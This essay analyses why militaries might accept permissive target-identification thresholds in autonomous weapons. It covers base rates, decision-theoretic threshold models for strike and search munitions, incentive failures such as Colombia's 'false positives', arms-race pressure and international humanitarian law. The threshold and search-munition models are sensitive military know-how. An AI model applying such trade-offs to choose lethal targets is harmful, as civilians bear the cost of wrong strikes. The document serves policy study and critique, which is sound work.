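# Do militaries have reasons to accept inaccurate autonomous targeting?

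## What accuracy means in targeting

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It has to establish from radar, video or other sensor data whether something is a target. It can miss a real enemy, or it can select a person or object that nobody may lawfully attack. With a given sensor and given software, the people who set the weapon up can make either mistake rarer only by making the other more common. Militaries may have reasons to accept a setting that produces many wrong identifications. An enemy who goes unrecognized may kill soldiers on their own side, and an army short of time or working radio links may prefer a weapon that fires on weak evidence to one that doesn't fire. But wrong identifications also waste weapons, since a missile fired at a farm truck can't be used against a tank. Whether a military gains or loses from such a permissive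 setting therefore depends on the circumstances. The answer also depends heavily on what "accurate" means, and soldiers, engineers and diplomats use the word for several different things.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years, A News reported. The *Rolling text* (2025) of their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) provisionally describes such a system as one or more weapons combined with sensors, software or other technology that together can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained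 that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon can meet this description without artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that seeks out radars, entered service in the late 1980s, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) classes it as an early autonomous weapon with simple and predictable tracking.

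A target-suggestion system is software that proposes people or objects to strike and leaves approval to a person; official texts call it a decision-support system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), drawing on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, describes Israel's Lavender as a system that scores individuals on phone and messaging metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of residence, then ranks them by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits an American system, Maven, with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

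Wood and colleagues insist on distinguishing systems that suggest targets from autonomous weapons because criticisms of one often don't apply to the other. A major worry about target suggestions is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. With autonomous weapons, no person checks the output at the moment of attack, so the main concern is how well the machine performs. In practice, the two types can be hard to separate. Some Ukrainian drones, for example, have a "last mile" module that takes over the final approach if jamming cuts the operator's link.

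Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sorts systems by how much control a human keeps. A semi-autonomous system stops and waits for approval, a supervised one continues unless someone halts it, and a fully autonomous one runs without anyone able to intervene in time to prevent harm. Two weapons with identical recognition software can therefore make mistakes at the same rate but cause very different amounts of harm.

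### Hitting a point and choosing it

On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school was fewer than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Katie Livingstone writes in Air Force Times that, according to CNN's sources, who were briefed on preliminary findings, US Central Command drew up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. If that is right, the missile worked correctly and hit the point its users had chosen, which was a school.

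Engineers have spent decades improving how close a munition lands to its aimpoint, and people usually mean this when they call a weapon "precise". Statisticians use "precision" to mean the share of correct identifications, which is the fraction of everything flagged as a target that really is one. A bomb can therefore land very close to its aimpoint even when many entries on the target list are misidentified.

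Whether something is a legitimate target depends partly on law. Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, matter most. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. None of the three rules explicitly sets a percentage of certainty that attackers must reach.

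*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and singling out the person or object to attack. An error in any of them can send an accurately guided missile to the wrong place. According to the preliminary account, the failure at Minab was in the information.

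### Counting the errors

A false positive is a person or object wrongly identified as a lawful target. A false negative is a real target that the system fails to identify. Recognition software commonly gives each candidate a score, which users may read as the probability that the candidate is a real target. A system or commander attacks when that probability is above the strike threshold. Lowering the threshold turns some false negatives into hits but also adds false positives.

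In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 people, 20,000 are fighters whom the attacker may lawfully target. At a strict setting, targeting software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. At a looser setting, it flags 95 per cent of the fighters and 3 per cent of everyone else.

| | Stricter setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 | 19,000 |
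| Fighters missed | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 9,800 | 29,400 |
| Classifications that are right | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Share of correct identifications | 65% | 39% |

At the stricter setting, 98.8 per cent of the classifications are right, yet 35 per cent of the people flagged are not fighters. The first figure is high mainly because it counts the 970,200 people whom the software correctly does not flag. A program that never flagged anybody would still be 98 per cent accurate.

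Loosening the threshold lowers overall accuracy by less than two percentage points, but it flags 1,000 more fighters and wrongly flags 19,600 more inhabitants. Fewer than one in twenty of the added names belong to fighters, although fighters still make up 39 per cent of the whole list. Anyone deciding whether to loosen a threshold needs the figure for the added names, which an average over the whole list hides. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much the military loses from missing a fighter and from a wrong strike. If the software only suggests targets, a reviewer with enough time and independent information may still remove some of the wrong names before a strike.

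A manufacturer's claim that its product is "90 per cent accurate" can mean several things. If it means that 90 per cent of all classifications are right, the system could find 18,000 of the fighters and wrongly flag 98,000 other people. If it means that 90 per cent of the people flagged are fighters, a system that finds the same 18,000 wrongly flags only 2,000. If it means that the system finds 90 per cent of the fighters, the claim puts no limit on how many other people are wrongly flagged. In a missile brochure, it may mean only that nine shots in ten land near the aimpoint.

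Accuracy usually has a narrower technical meaning than most listeners suppose. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) summarizes a UN webinar at which one panelist defined accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions a model makes on its evaluators' test set. By this measure, a system that flags nobody scores very well when targets are rare.

Rarity does most of the work in the example. Write b for the base rate (the proportion of the population who are fighters), h for the proportion of fighters the system finds, and f for the proportion of others it wrongly flags. Then:

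share of correct identifications = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

At the stricter setting, the software flags 90 per cent of fighters (h) and 1 per cent of everyone else (f). If one person in five is a fighter, 96 per cent of the flags are right, but if only one in 500 is, that falls to 15 per cent. So a share of correct identifications measured in one place applies to another only if the mix of people there is similar.

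The same arithmetic can favour permissive settings. Scharre cites undersea warfare as a setting without civilians, and if nearly everything a sensor could flag as a target is one, a low threshold does little harm. But the mix of targets and non-targets can change during a campaign. When American Patriot air-defence batteries went to Iraq in 2003, their users expected heavy missile attack and gave the automated functions considerable freedom. In the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties, as Kelsey Atherton recounts in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The sky was full of friendly aircraft, and Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18.

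The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces US National Security Agency slides, dated 2012, that show a real choice of threshold over a whole population. The agency's analysts searched the records of about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan for people who moved and called like al-Qaeda couriers. They wrote that their algorithms could find couriers at very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them". At that setting the false alarm rate was 0.18 per cent, which Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) puts at about 99,000 people. More training examples cut the rate to 0.008 per cent, or about 4,400 people. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers. The improved version would find 500 of them, but about nine in ten of the phones it flagged would belong to people who weren't couriers.

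The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose reporting often took him to conflict areas. The slides describe a search for intelligence leads and contain no evidence that anyone launched a strike because of a score.

More data on each person can fail to fix this, as Pollanen (2025) shows in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*. A system might watch 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching, and flag anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has about a 3 in 10^35 chance of matching 15 indicators named in advance, but the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000. Innocent people match five on average, and about one in 4,400 matches at least 15, so a city of a million innocent people would produce about 226 false alerts.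 Pollanen's model treats all indicators alike and leaves out how many real targets the rule would catch, so we can infer little from it about the error rate of any system in use. But it does show why a long list of suspicious coincidences is weaker evidence than it looks when a computer has searched everyone for them.

Developers could at least make the problem visible by publishing the share of identifications that are correct at the threshold they actually use. In criminal justice, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) finds that the major validation studies of pretrial risk tools typically report an overall measure of how well the tool ranks people, but rarely the share of "high-risk" flags that prove right.

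### From the test to combat

Reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended under stated conditions, and predictability is how well its users can foresee what it will do and with what effects. Both differ from accuracy. A pressure mine reliably goes off under enough weight, but it cannot tell a soldier from a child. A recognition program may be right 95 times in 100 even though nobody can predict whether its mistakes will be spread evenly or all fall in one village on one foggy morning. Richard records a panelist's concern that treating accuracy and predictability as interchangeable would tie policy to numbers that nobody can substantiate under operational conditions. The terms are also politically sensitive. The experts' final report of September 2026 dropped its references to both predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots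 ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

An accuracy figure is only reliable for conditions like those of the test. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explains that developers commonly split one collection of data at random, then train the model on one part and test it on the other. Because the test images come from the same sources as the training images, such a test can show whether the model has merely memorized its examples, but not how it will perform in a season, landscape or war that the collection left out.

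The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an example that American Major General Daniel Simpson gave in 2021. Developers had trained an experimental targeting program to find one surface-to-surface missile, using data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 per cent.

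The second number is arguably worse, because a strike threshold protects people only if the probabilities behind it are roughly correct. If a commander had demanded 85 per cent certainty from that program, the rule would have looked strict but had almost no effect in practice.

Maven's published figures show a milder form of the same drop. Livingstone cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which the system correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the system's rate fell below 30 per cent. The figures are two years old and don't separate misses from false positives, but they do include a human benchmark, which many claims about accuracy lack. Scharre expects that under normal conditions an autonomous system may well do better than people.

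Enemies also reduce accuracy by using camouflage, which causes false negatives, and decoys, which cause false positives. These may not resemble anything in the test data, because the opponent devises them after the weapon appears. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives against targets in the open, so a military that expects that kind of war has less reason to discount its test results.

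Measured accuracy also depends on the labels, the record of which training examples really were targets. The NSA's analysts had seven known courier phones as examples of targets, and they assumed that phones drawn at random from Pakistan belonged to non-targets. The advertised training set for the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, has more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues point out is less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that tests must reproduce the kinds of data and tasks a system will handle in use. He also asks whether good test results are enough when nobody can see how the system reached them, since it may have found right answers for wrong reasons.

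Combat mostly does not supply the missing evidence. In a test, someone knows which objects were tanks. After a strike, the attacker often cannot reach the site, cannot question the dead, and has no record of the fighters the software missed. If the attacker records everyone it killed as an enemy, its statistics will omit the false positives, and the next version of the software may be trained on them as correct identifications. Better figures would require investigators. Livingstone, citing Politico, writes that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one in early 2026.

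## Models of when a military gains from a permissive threshold

Suppose a commander has to decide whether to strike something that is a real target with probability p. Hitting a real target is worth B to the military. A wrong strike costs the military L, which covers only what the military itself pays, such as its own dead if the object turns out to be friendly, or a quarrel with an ally. Any strike, right or wrong, also costs c, because it uses up a munition and may give away the position of whoever fired. The expected gain from attacking is

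p × B − (1 − p) × L − c

which is above zero when

p > (L + c) / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the strike threshold that serves the military best. Harm to civilians affects this threshold only to the extent that the military bears the consequences. The numbers in the table are invented, and B is always 10.

| Cost of a wrong strike (L) | Cost of any strike (c) | Best threshold | A situation it might describe |
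|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0.90 | Friendly aircraft fill the sky |
| 10 | 1 | 0.55 | A wrong strike costs as much as a hit gains |
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | Strangers bear nearly all the harm, and munitions are cheap |
| 1 | 8 | 0.82 | Strangers bear nearly all the harm, but munitions are scarce |

At a threshold of 0.18, the military gains by attacking an object that has only a one-in-five chance of being a target. When munitions are scarce, the threshold rises to 0.82, even though a mistaken strike does the military no more harm than before. A high threshold therefore doesn't prove that a military cares about civilians, since it may only be saving munitions.

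Suppose L and c are both 1, and each wrong strike also does 89 units of harm to civilians. A decision-maker who counted that harm would raise the threshold from 0.18 to 0.91. Economists call harm that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality, and much of the case for expecting militaries to set permissive thresholds depends on this one.

B is the gain compared with not striking, so it includes the lives of soldiers whom a surviving enemy would have killed. If L is 10 and c is 1, raising B from 10 to 50 lowers the threshold from 0.55 to 0.18. An army that urgently needs to protect its own troops can therefore choose the same threshold as one that is indifferent to its mistakes.

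### A munition with one shot

A mistaken attack loses more than the price of the munition, because a weapon that dives on the wrong object can't go on to find the right one. Jacques (2002), at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, derived a formula for this effect in weapons that search an area by themselves, in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*. The formula can be applied to a munition that searches 50 square kilometres for one target, recognizes it four times in five, and destroys it in four attacks out of five. The mission then succeeds about 62 per cent of the time if the munition would attack one wrong object per 1,000 square kilometres, 50 per cent at one per 100, and 13 per cent at one per 10.

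Jacques writes that earlier analyses found that the success of such weapons depends most on the rate of false attacks. The rate depends on the terrain as well as the software. He expects far fewer false attacks from a munition searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than from one searching for a command van near a highway junction.

*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) treats this as a choice of threshold. In its first example, the search area holds one real target and an average of 25 objects that could fool the sensor. The paper looks for the threshold that maximizes the chance of attacking the real target, first with no limit on false attacks and then with a cap of 20 per cent. The last row of the table applies the paper's formula to a munition that attacks whatever it meets.

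| Setting | Chance of recognizing the target | Chance of flagging each false target | Flights that attack the target | Flights that attack something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the mission, no cap | 72% | 2.5% | 53.5% | 31.8% |
| Best with a 20% cap on false attacks | 56% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 20% |
| Attack everything | 100% | 100% | 4% | 96% |

A planner who doesn't care what the false targets are would still reject the munition that attacks everything, because it almost never reaches the right object. But the same planner would accept a wrong attack on nearly a third of flights. Removing the cap adds about five hits and about twelve wrong attacks per hundred munitions. A self-interested planner would therefore avoid a recklessly loose threshold here, but would still choose a looser one than anyone who cared about the false targets would want.

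In Kish and colleagues' model, the cap on the rate of false attacks is an input chosen by the designer or mission planner. They say that a low rate is crucial if soldiers are to accept autonomous operation. A false target in the model could be a decoy, a burnt-out tank or a bus.

When real targets are plentiful, a stricter setting does less to reduce the chance of attacking one, because a munition that fails to recognize one target will probably meet another. In an example with about five real targets and fifty false ones, a munition at the best uncapped setting recognizes only 51 per cent of the real targets it encounters, yet 79 per cent of flights end in an attack on a real target.

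Dwindling flight time has the opposite effect. A munition about to run out of fuel gains nothing by waiting for a later target, so in both of these examples the best uncapped threshold loosens during the flight until the munition will attack anything. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. Varying the threshold raised the chance of attacking a target by at most 3.4 per cent over the best fixed setting in the first example and 3.6 per cent in the second. An air force could therefore rule out the tactic by fixing the threshold, with little effect on the chance of attacking a target.

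In their last example, a cap on false attacks sharply reduces attacks on the target, mostly because the munition searches too large an area. The planner knows roughly where the target is, and the munition spirals outward from that point. With no cap, it attacks the target on 61.5 per cent of flights. A 20 per cent cap on false attacks cuts this to 5.7 per cent. The munition keeps searching out to ten standard deviations from the expected position, where there is almost nothing to find except false targets. When the researchers let the sensor switch off partway out, performance improved substantially. By their formula, a munition that stopped searching at two standard deviations would meet the cap and still attack the target on about 55 per cent of flights.

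### Who pays for a wrong strike

Civilians can rarely make the military compensate them for accidental harm. Crootof (2026) points out in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that neither international nor domestic law gives them a remedy. L is therefore small when the victims are strangers, unless something else raises it.

Political consequences can give a military reason to set a stricter threshold. An article in War on the Rocks describes how, under British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and the policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. A lawful strike can still anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, split a coalition, or end the cooperation of local people who supply intelligence. Losing informants also makes the next identification less certain. These incentives are weakened because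 the political damage comes late and falls on a whole government, while the unit that carried out the strike gets the credit at once.

Some evidence suggests that missions can become safer for civilians and more successful at the same time. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents whose investigators attributed half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. The success rate of special operations missions rose as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so the finding doesn't establish that stricter thresholds made missions more successful, but it counts against the view that sparing civilians had to make them less so.

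Sending machines instead of people lowers c, because a failed attack no longer kills a crew. That may increase the number of strikes as well as the willingness to make each one. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a 2024 position paper, argues that an aggressor with soldiers on the ground risks their lives, and that without them frequent wars become politically easier. However, L rises towards the 90 in the first row of the invented numbers when a military's own soldiers are close to the target, because the unidentified person on the screen may be one of them.

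Cheap munitions lower c too. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, says war has entered an era of "precise mass", in which nearly any country can field guided weapons in large numbers. He told Lindsay, in *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, that the Houthis in Yemen had fired drones costing perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 at American ships, which responded with missiles costing $2 million each. He argues that armed forces can take more risk in developing and fielding cheap systems because they will soon replace them.

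Horowitz is mainly concerned with the risk that a system won't work, which is different from accepting strikes on the wrong people, but the same arithmetic applies. When a mistake does the military little harm (L = 1), cutting the cost of a munition, c, from 8 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.82 to 0.18. When a mistake does it great harm (L = 90), the same cut lowers the threshold only from 0.98 to 0.91. Cheaper munitions therefore make a military much more permissive only if its mistakes already do it little harm.

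Sending more munitions also helps less if they fly the same path in the same direction. Jacques warns that they will tend to make the same mistakes, so a second one may dive on the decoy that fooled the first. He recommends sending them in from different directions.

### Errors that nobody counts

A military can respond only to the errors it knows about. If it discovers one wrong strike in ten, a true L of 10 works like an L of 1, and with c at 1 the threshold falls from 0.55 to 0.18. The effect is larger if wrong strikes are recorded as successes. With the same starting numbers, a unit that can pass off half of its wrong strikes as enemy kills gets its best recorded results with a threshold of 0.10. If it can pass off 55 per cent, the threshold falls to zero, and the unit improves its record by attacking anything.

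In an extreme case of rewarding body counts, Colombian government policy between 2003 and 2008 rewarded soldiers for killing guerrillas. The Pulitzer Center, citing Human Rights Watch, reports bonuses of up to 30 million pesos (then $15,000) for soldiers who killed six or more "enemies", and medals and extra leave for units with high body counts. Soldiers murdered civilians and presented the bodies as guerrillas, a practice known in Colombia as "false positives". According to the UN human rights commissioner, there may have been as many as 5,000 victims.

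*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) models an officer who can raise the count of dead guerrillas either by fighting them or by killing civilians, and who can more easily pass civilians off as guerrillas where courts are weak. Across Colombian municipalities, murders of civilians rose more where courts were weaker and where colonels, who were competing for promotion to general, commanded more of the brigades. Security did not discernibly improve in areas with more colonels. The killings declined after the press exposed them in 2008. The researchers caution that their estimates don't establish causation, although the pattern fits their model well.

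These killings were deliberate, so they are not evidence of how well anyone can recognize a target. They are relevant to autonomous targeting because the officers who choose the software's threshold have careers to advance. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite the American war in Vietnam, where promotion depended on body counts. One soldier recalled a rule of thumb that anyone dead and Vietnamese was Viet Cong.

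Companies that build the software have mixed incentives. Military contractors don't face product liability, Crootof writes, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses from defects. In her view, contractors make dependable products because they want the next contract. That incentive is weaker when the buyer can't tell a dependable product from a poor one. The buyer will also hear sooner about missed enemies who went on to kill its soldiers than about wrong strikes on strangers, which may give a contractor reason to err toward a permissive threshold.

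In early 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, told the Pentagon that its Claude model wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the product a supply chain risk, which Crootof regards as an attempt to punish the company and deter others. Horowitz told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of large language models, but that the Pentagon wasn't trying to build such weapons with them. Either way, other contractors have now seen that a company can suffer for being candid about reliability.

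### Speed, jamming and rivals

Commanders can often look again before striking, an option the basic formula leaves out. Suppose a second look would settle whether the object is a target, but a real target may escape in the meantime. Accuracy and speed then conflict only to the extent that checking lets targets escape. With B and L still at 10 and c at 1, the commander should always check first if the target never escapes. If it escapes half the time, striking at once is better only when p is above 0.71. If it always escapes, the threshold returns to 0.55.

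Checking a target is riskier when the enemy is fast, and jamming can make it impossible. Horowitz calls autonomy over the last stretch of a drone's flight "an absolute necessity" for militaries that expect to lose the link to the operator. ARI, an American policy group, accepts in an April 2026 paper that lost communications make the strongest operational case for autonomy. It adds that lost communications also leave nobody able to stop a mistaken attack, and that today's software is most fragile in the conditions where autonomy is most useful. The formula may therefore give a lower threshold when the estimate of p is least reliable.

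How much time checking takes is debatable. The War on the Rocks article calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision. That assumes decisions are made one at a time, whereas twenty teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour per decision. The article proposes having AI check the targeting as well, for instance by flagging sensitivities within a coalition or critiquing each recommendation as a hostile reviewer would. It concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. If this remedy works, a military could move faster without loosening its threshold, but the article doesn't report any trial of it.

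Rivals add another kind of time pressure. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) recalls that Robert Work, as US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors handed control to machines that could "make decisions faster, even if they're bad". Scharre fears a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each side skimps on testing because it expects the other to, though he didn't think military spending on AI amounted to an arms race when he wrote.

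A small game shows when that fear is justified. Two rivals each choose between testing a system fully and rushing it into service. If only one side rushes, it gains 2 and the other loses 2. If both rush, neither gains an advantage. Accidents and wrong strikes also subtract some amount from the result of any side that rushes. If that amount is 1, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, and both end up 1 worse off than if both had tested. If it is 3, neither side gains by rushing.

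Nobody knows in advance how large the losses from accidents will be. Scharre emphasizes that accident rates for new technologies are unknown and that organizations may distort their own perception of risk. A state that expects a loss of 1 from accidents when the actual loss will be 3 deploys too soon and ends up worse off than if it had waited.

His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash killing 19 service members. The people at risk were American crews, whom the US military has strong reasons to protect. If a deadline could outweigh their safety, it could more easily outweigh the safety of foreign civilians.

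Fear of losing also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces. If the same holds for conventional war, the side that thinks it is behind will be more tempted to field a weapon early.

American leaders have made the competitive argument in official strategies. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, issued a strategy to accelerate its "military AI dominance". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The Navy adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's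 *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the memorandum for measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability. The memorandum does call adoption rates "decisive variables", but it covers many kinds of AI, including data management and combat simulation. It is therefore evidence of a preference for speed, not that anyone has lowered a strike threshold.

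### Whether commanders would use a weapon they distrust

Horowitz disputes the suggestion that militaries would accept bad weapons. "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries," he told Schneider. An unreliable or unsafe weapon by definition doesn't work well, and the commanders and operators whose lives depend on it have strong reasons to get it right. His standard for fielding an autonomous weapon is that it should be at least as good as existing weapons.

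Horowitz (2016) had made a similar case a decade earlier in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*. He judged militaries very unlikely to use autonomous munitions unless they were demonstrably better than semi-autonomous ones, because commanders want control. He added that if commanders had to answer for what these weapons did, they would use them only when highly confident that the situation was suitable.

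This argument is persuasive about errors that endanger the user. A missile that hits its own side doesn't work, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who are much more worried about these weapons than Horowitz is, also say that poor reliability in unfamiliar places threatens military effectiveness. But a drone that kills every fighter in a village and several farmers may work very well from its operator's point of view. Horowitz's safeguards for the farmers are the law of war and human responsibility for the use of force. He acknowledges in the 2016 essay that this responsibility can be weak in practice, noting that nobody was personally held to account for the 2003 Patriot malfunction.

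Horowitz also makes an exception for senior leaders, who aren't necessarily subject to the training, procedures and incentives that apply to soldiers in the field. He worries more about these leaders trusting AI tools too much than about a rogue drone swarm. In the formula, L may be low for people far from the fighting even when it is high for the operator.

In his 2016 study of operational risk, Scharre starts from the same self-interest but reaches a more cautious conclusion. He points out that many weapons can share one flaw. An autonomous weapon that mistook friendly forces for the enemy could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, and others of its type could do the same simultaneously. Enemies would have strong reason to cause such a failure by hacking the weapons or exploiting their predictable behaviour. He therefore wants a human fail-safe wherever possible, though he recognizes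 that this can put a military at a disadvantage.

As Scharre's point shows, the formula wrongly treats fifty mistakes at once as no worse than fifty separate ones. An army can withstand separate mistakes, but it might lose a battle if it struck its own units fifty times in an hour. A prudent commander would therefore demand more certainty from linked weapons than the average harm from an error suggests.

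The two men disagree less than their reputations suggest. Scharre agrees that militaries want trusted systems and control over their own forces, but he doubts that this desire reliably holds up under competition. He also doesn't accept slow bureaucracy as a safeguard. The F-35 fighter, for example, took 25 years to go from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it entered production before its first test flight.

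Nobody has measured B, L or c for a real armed force, so calculation can't settle their disagreement. A modeller can justify almost any threshold by changing the assumptions about who bears the harm from errors, how many errors come to light and whether taking a second look means losing the target. The formula also takes p as given, although software can be very overconfident, as the experimental Air Force targeting program was. It ignores the new enemies that a wrong strike may create. It also treats breaking the law as a loss to be weighed against the gain from a strike, whereas a soldier may refuse an unlawful strike however large the gain. These models can show what would make a permissive threshold attractive, but they can't show that any military has chosen one.

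### Forces that want indiscriminate harm

The analysis so far assumes that hitting the wrong person never helps the military. But a force that wants to terrorize a population or empty a district gains from killing civilians. If the gain from each civilian killed is G, which is smaller than B, then replacing L with −G gives a threshold of (c − G) / (B − G). This is below zero when G exceeds c. For example, if c is 1 and G is 2, the force benefits from attacking anyone, even someone it knows is a civilian.

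Such a force does not need weapons that accurately tell fighters from civilians, so money spent on improving that accuracy would be wasted. It would still want weapons that avoid harming its own people and, if it were hunting one ethnic or political group, software that accurately identifies members of that group. Horowitz's claim that militaries want their weapons to work still holds here, but that motive would not protect civilians.

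Such a force also has reason to prefer machines to soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Horowitz told Lindsay that autocracies have a stronger incentive to cut people out of military decisions because they don't trust their own people. A government can distrust its soldiers without wanting to kill civilians, and many autocracies would rather use their missiles on enemy tanks. But if a government has both motives, the military benefits of accuracy give it no reason to tighten its threshold.

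## What the law of war requires and what it rewards

A very low threshold can serve a military best, so the law of war matters as a possible minimum. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, though much of it binds them as customary law. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they aren't attacking civilians. Article 50 says that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but neither article sets a numerical threshold.

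Britain and several other states declared when they joined the Protocol that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The duty therefore varies with the attacker's means. A drone crew with an hour of fuel and a clear view has to look longer than a platoon under fire. An army that buys weapons without a data link could then claim that a second look wasn't feasible. The Protocol partly closes this loophole by also requiring feasible precautions in the choice of weapon, so a critic can challenge the decision to send a weapon that nobody could recall.

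Taken literally, the rule about doubt would forbid almost every attack, since some doubt nearly always remains. Britain declared that the rule applies only to substantial doubt that persists after the attacker has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The Pentagon used to deny, in its law of war manual, that customary law presumes people to be civilians. In 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets, but it didn't specify how strong that information must be.

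In practice, lawyers rely on what is reasonable. In the 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces sniped at and shelled Sarajevo, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said prosecutors must show that no reasonable person in the attacker's position could have taken the victim for a combatant. American forces use "reasonable certainty" as their standard for identifying a target. In 2013, the Obama administration set a higher standard of "near certainty" for drone strikes away from active battlefields.

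These phrases can be ranked by the degree of confidence they express, but none specifies a probability. In the earlier example of a million inhabitants, a person flagged at the stricter setting had a 65 per cent chance of being a fighter. Few lawyers would call that reasonable certainty if the flag were the only evidence, but the Protocol contains no figure that would make 65 per cent too low or 90 per cent enough.

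Lawyers also disagree about whether reasonable certainty is a fixed level or varies with the stakes. If it varies, soldiers who may die if they hesitate can attack on weaker evidence than a staff officer choosing a target for next week. The legal standard, like the self-interested threshold, would then fall as the benefit of a hit rises. But a reasonable attacker has to give weight to the person who may be a civilian, whereas under the formula that person mattered only if harming them also harmed the military.

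### Two rulings on inaccurate weapons

The Yugoslavia tribunal twice had to decide what a weapon's inaccuracy proved about the people who fired it. Milan Martić, who led a breakaway Serb territory in Croatia, had rockets fired at Zagreb on two successive days in May 1995, after a Croatian offensive. The attacks killed seven people and wounded more than 200. The rockets were unguided M-87 Orkans, each of which scattered 288 bomblets over about two hectares. Martić's forces fired them from close to their maximum range of 50 kilometres, at which a rocket could land about 1,000 metres off target in any direction.

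The trial judges found in 2007 that the Orkan could not hit a specific target from that distance. Zagreb contained military targets, but the judges considered this irrelevant because nobody could have aimed the rocket at them. They concluded that Martić had deliberately attacked civilians, and the appeal judges upheld the finding. The judges had evidence besides the rocket's inaccuracy, since Martić had threatened beforehand to attack the city.

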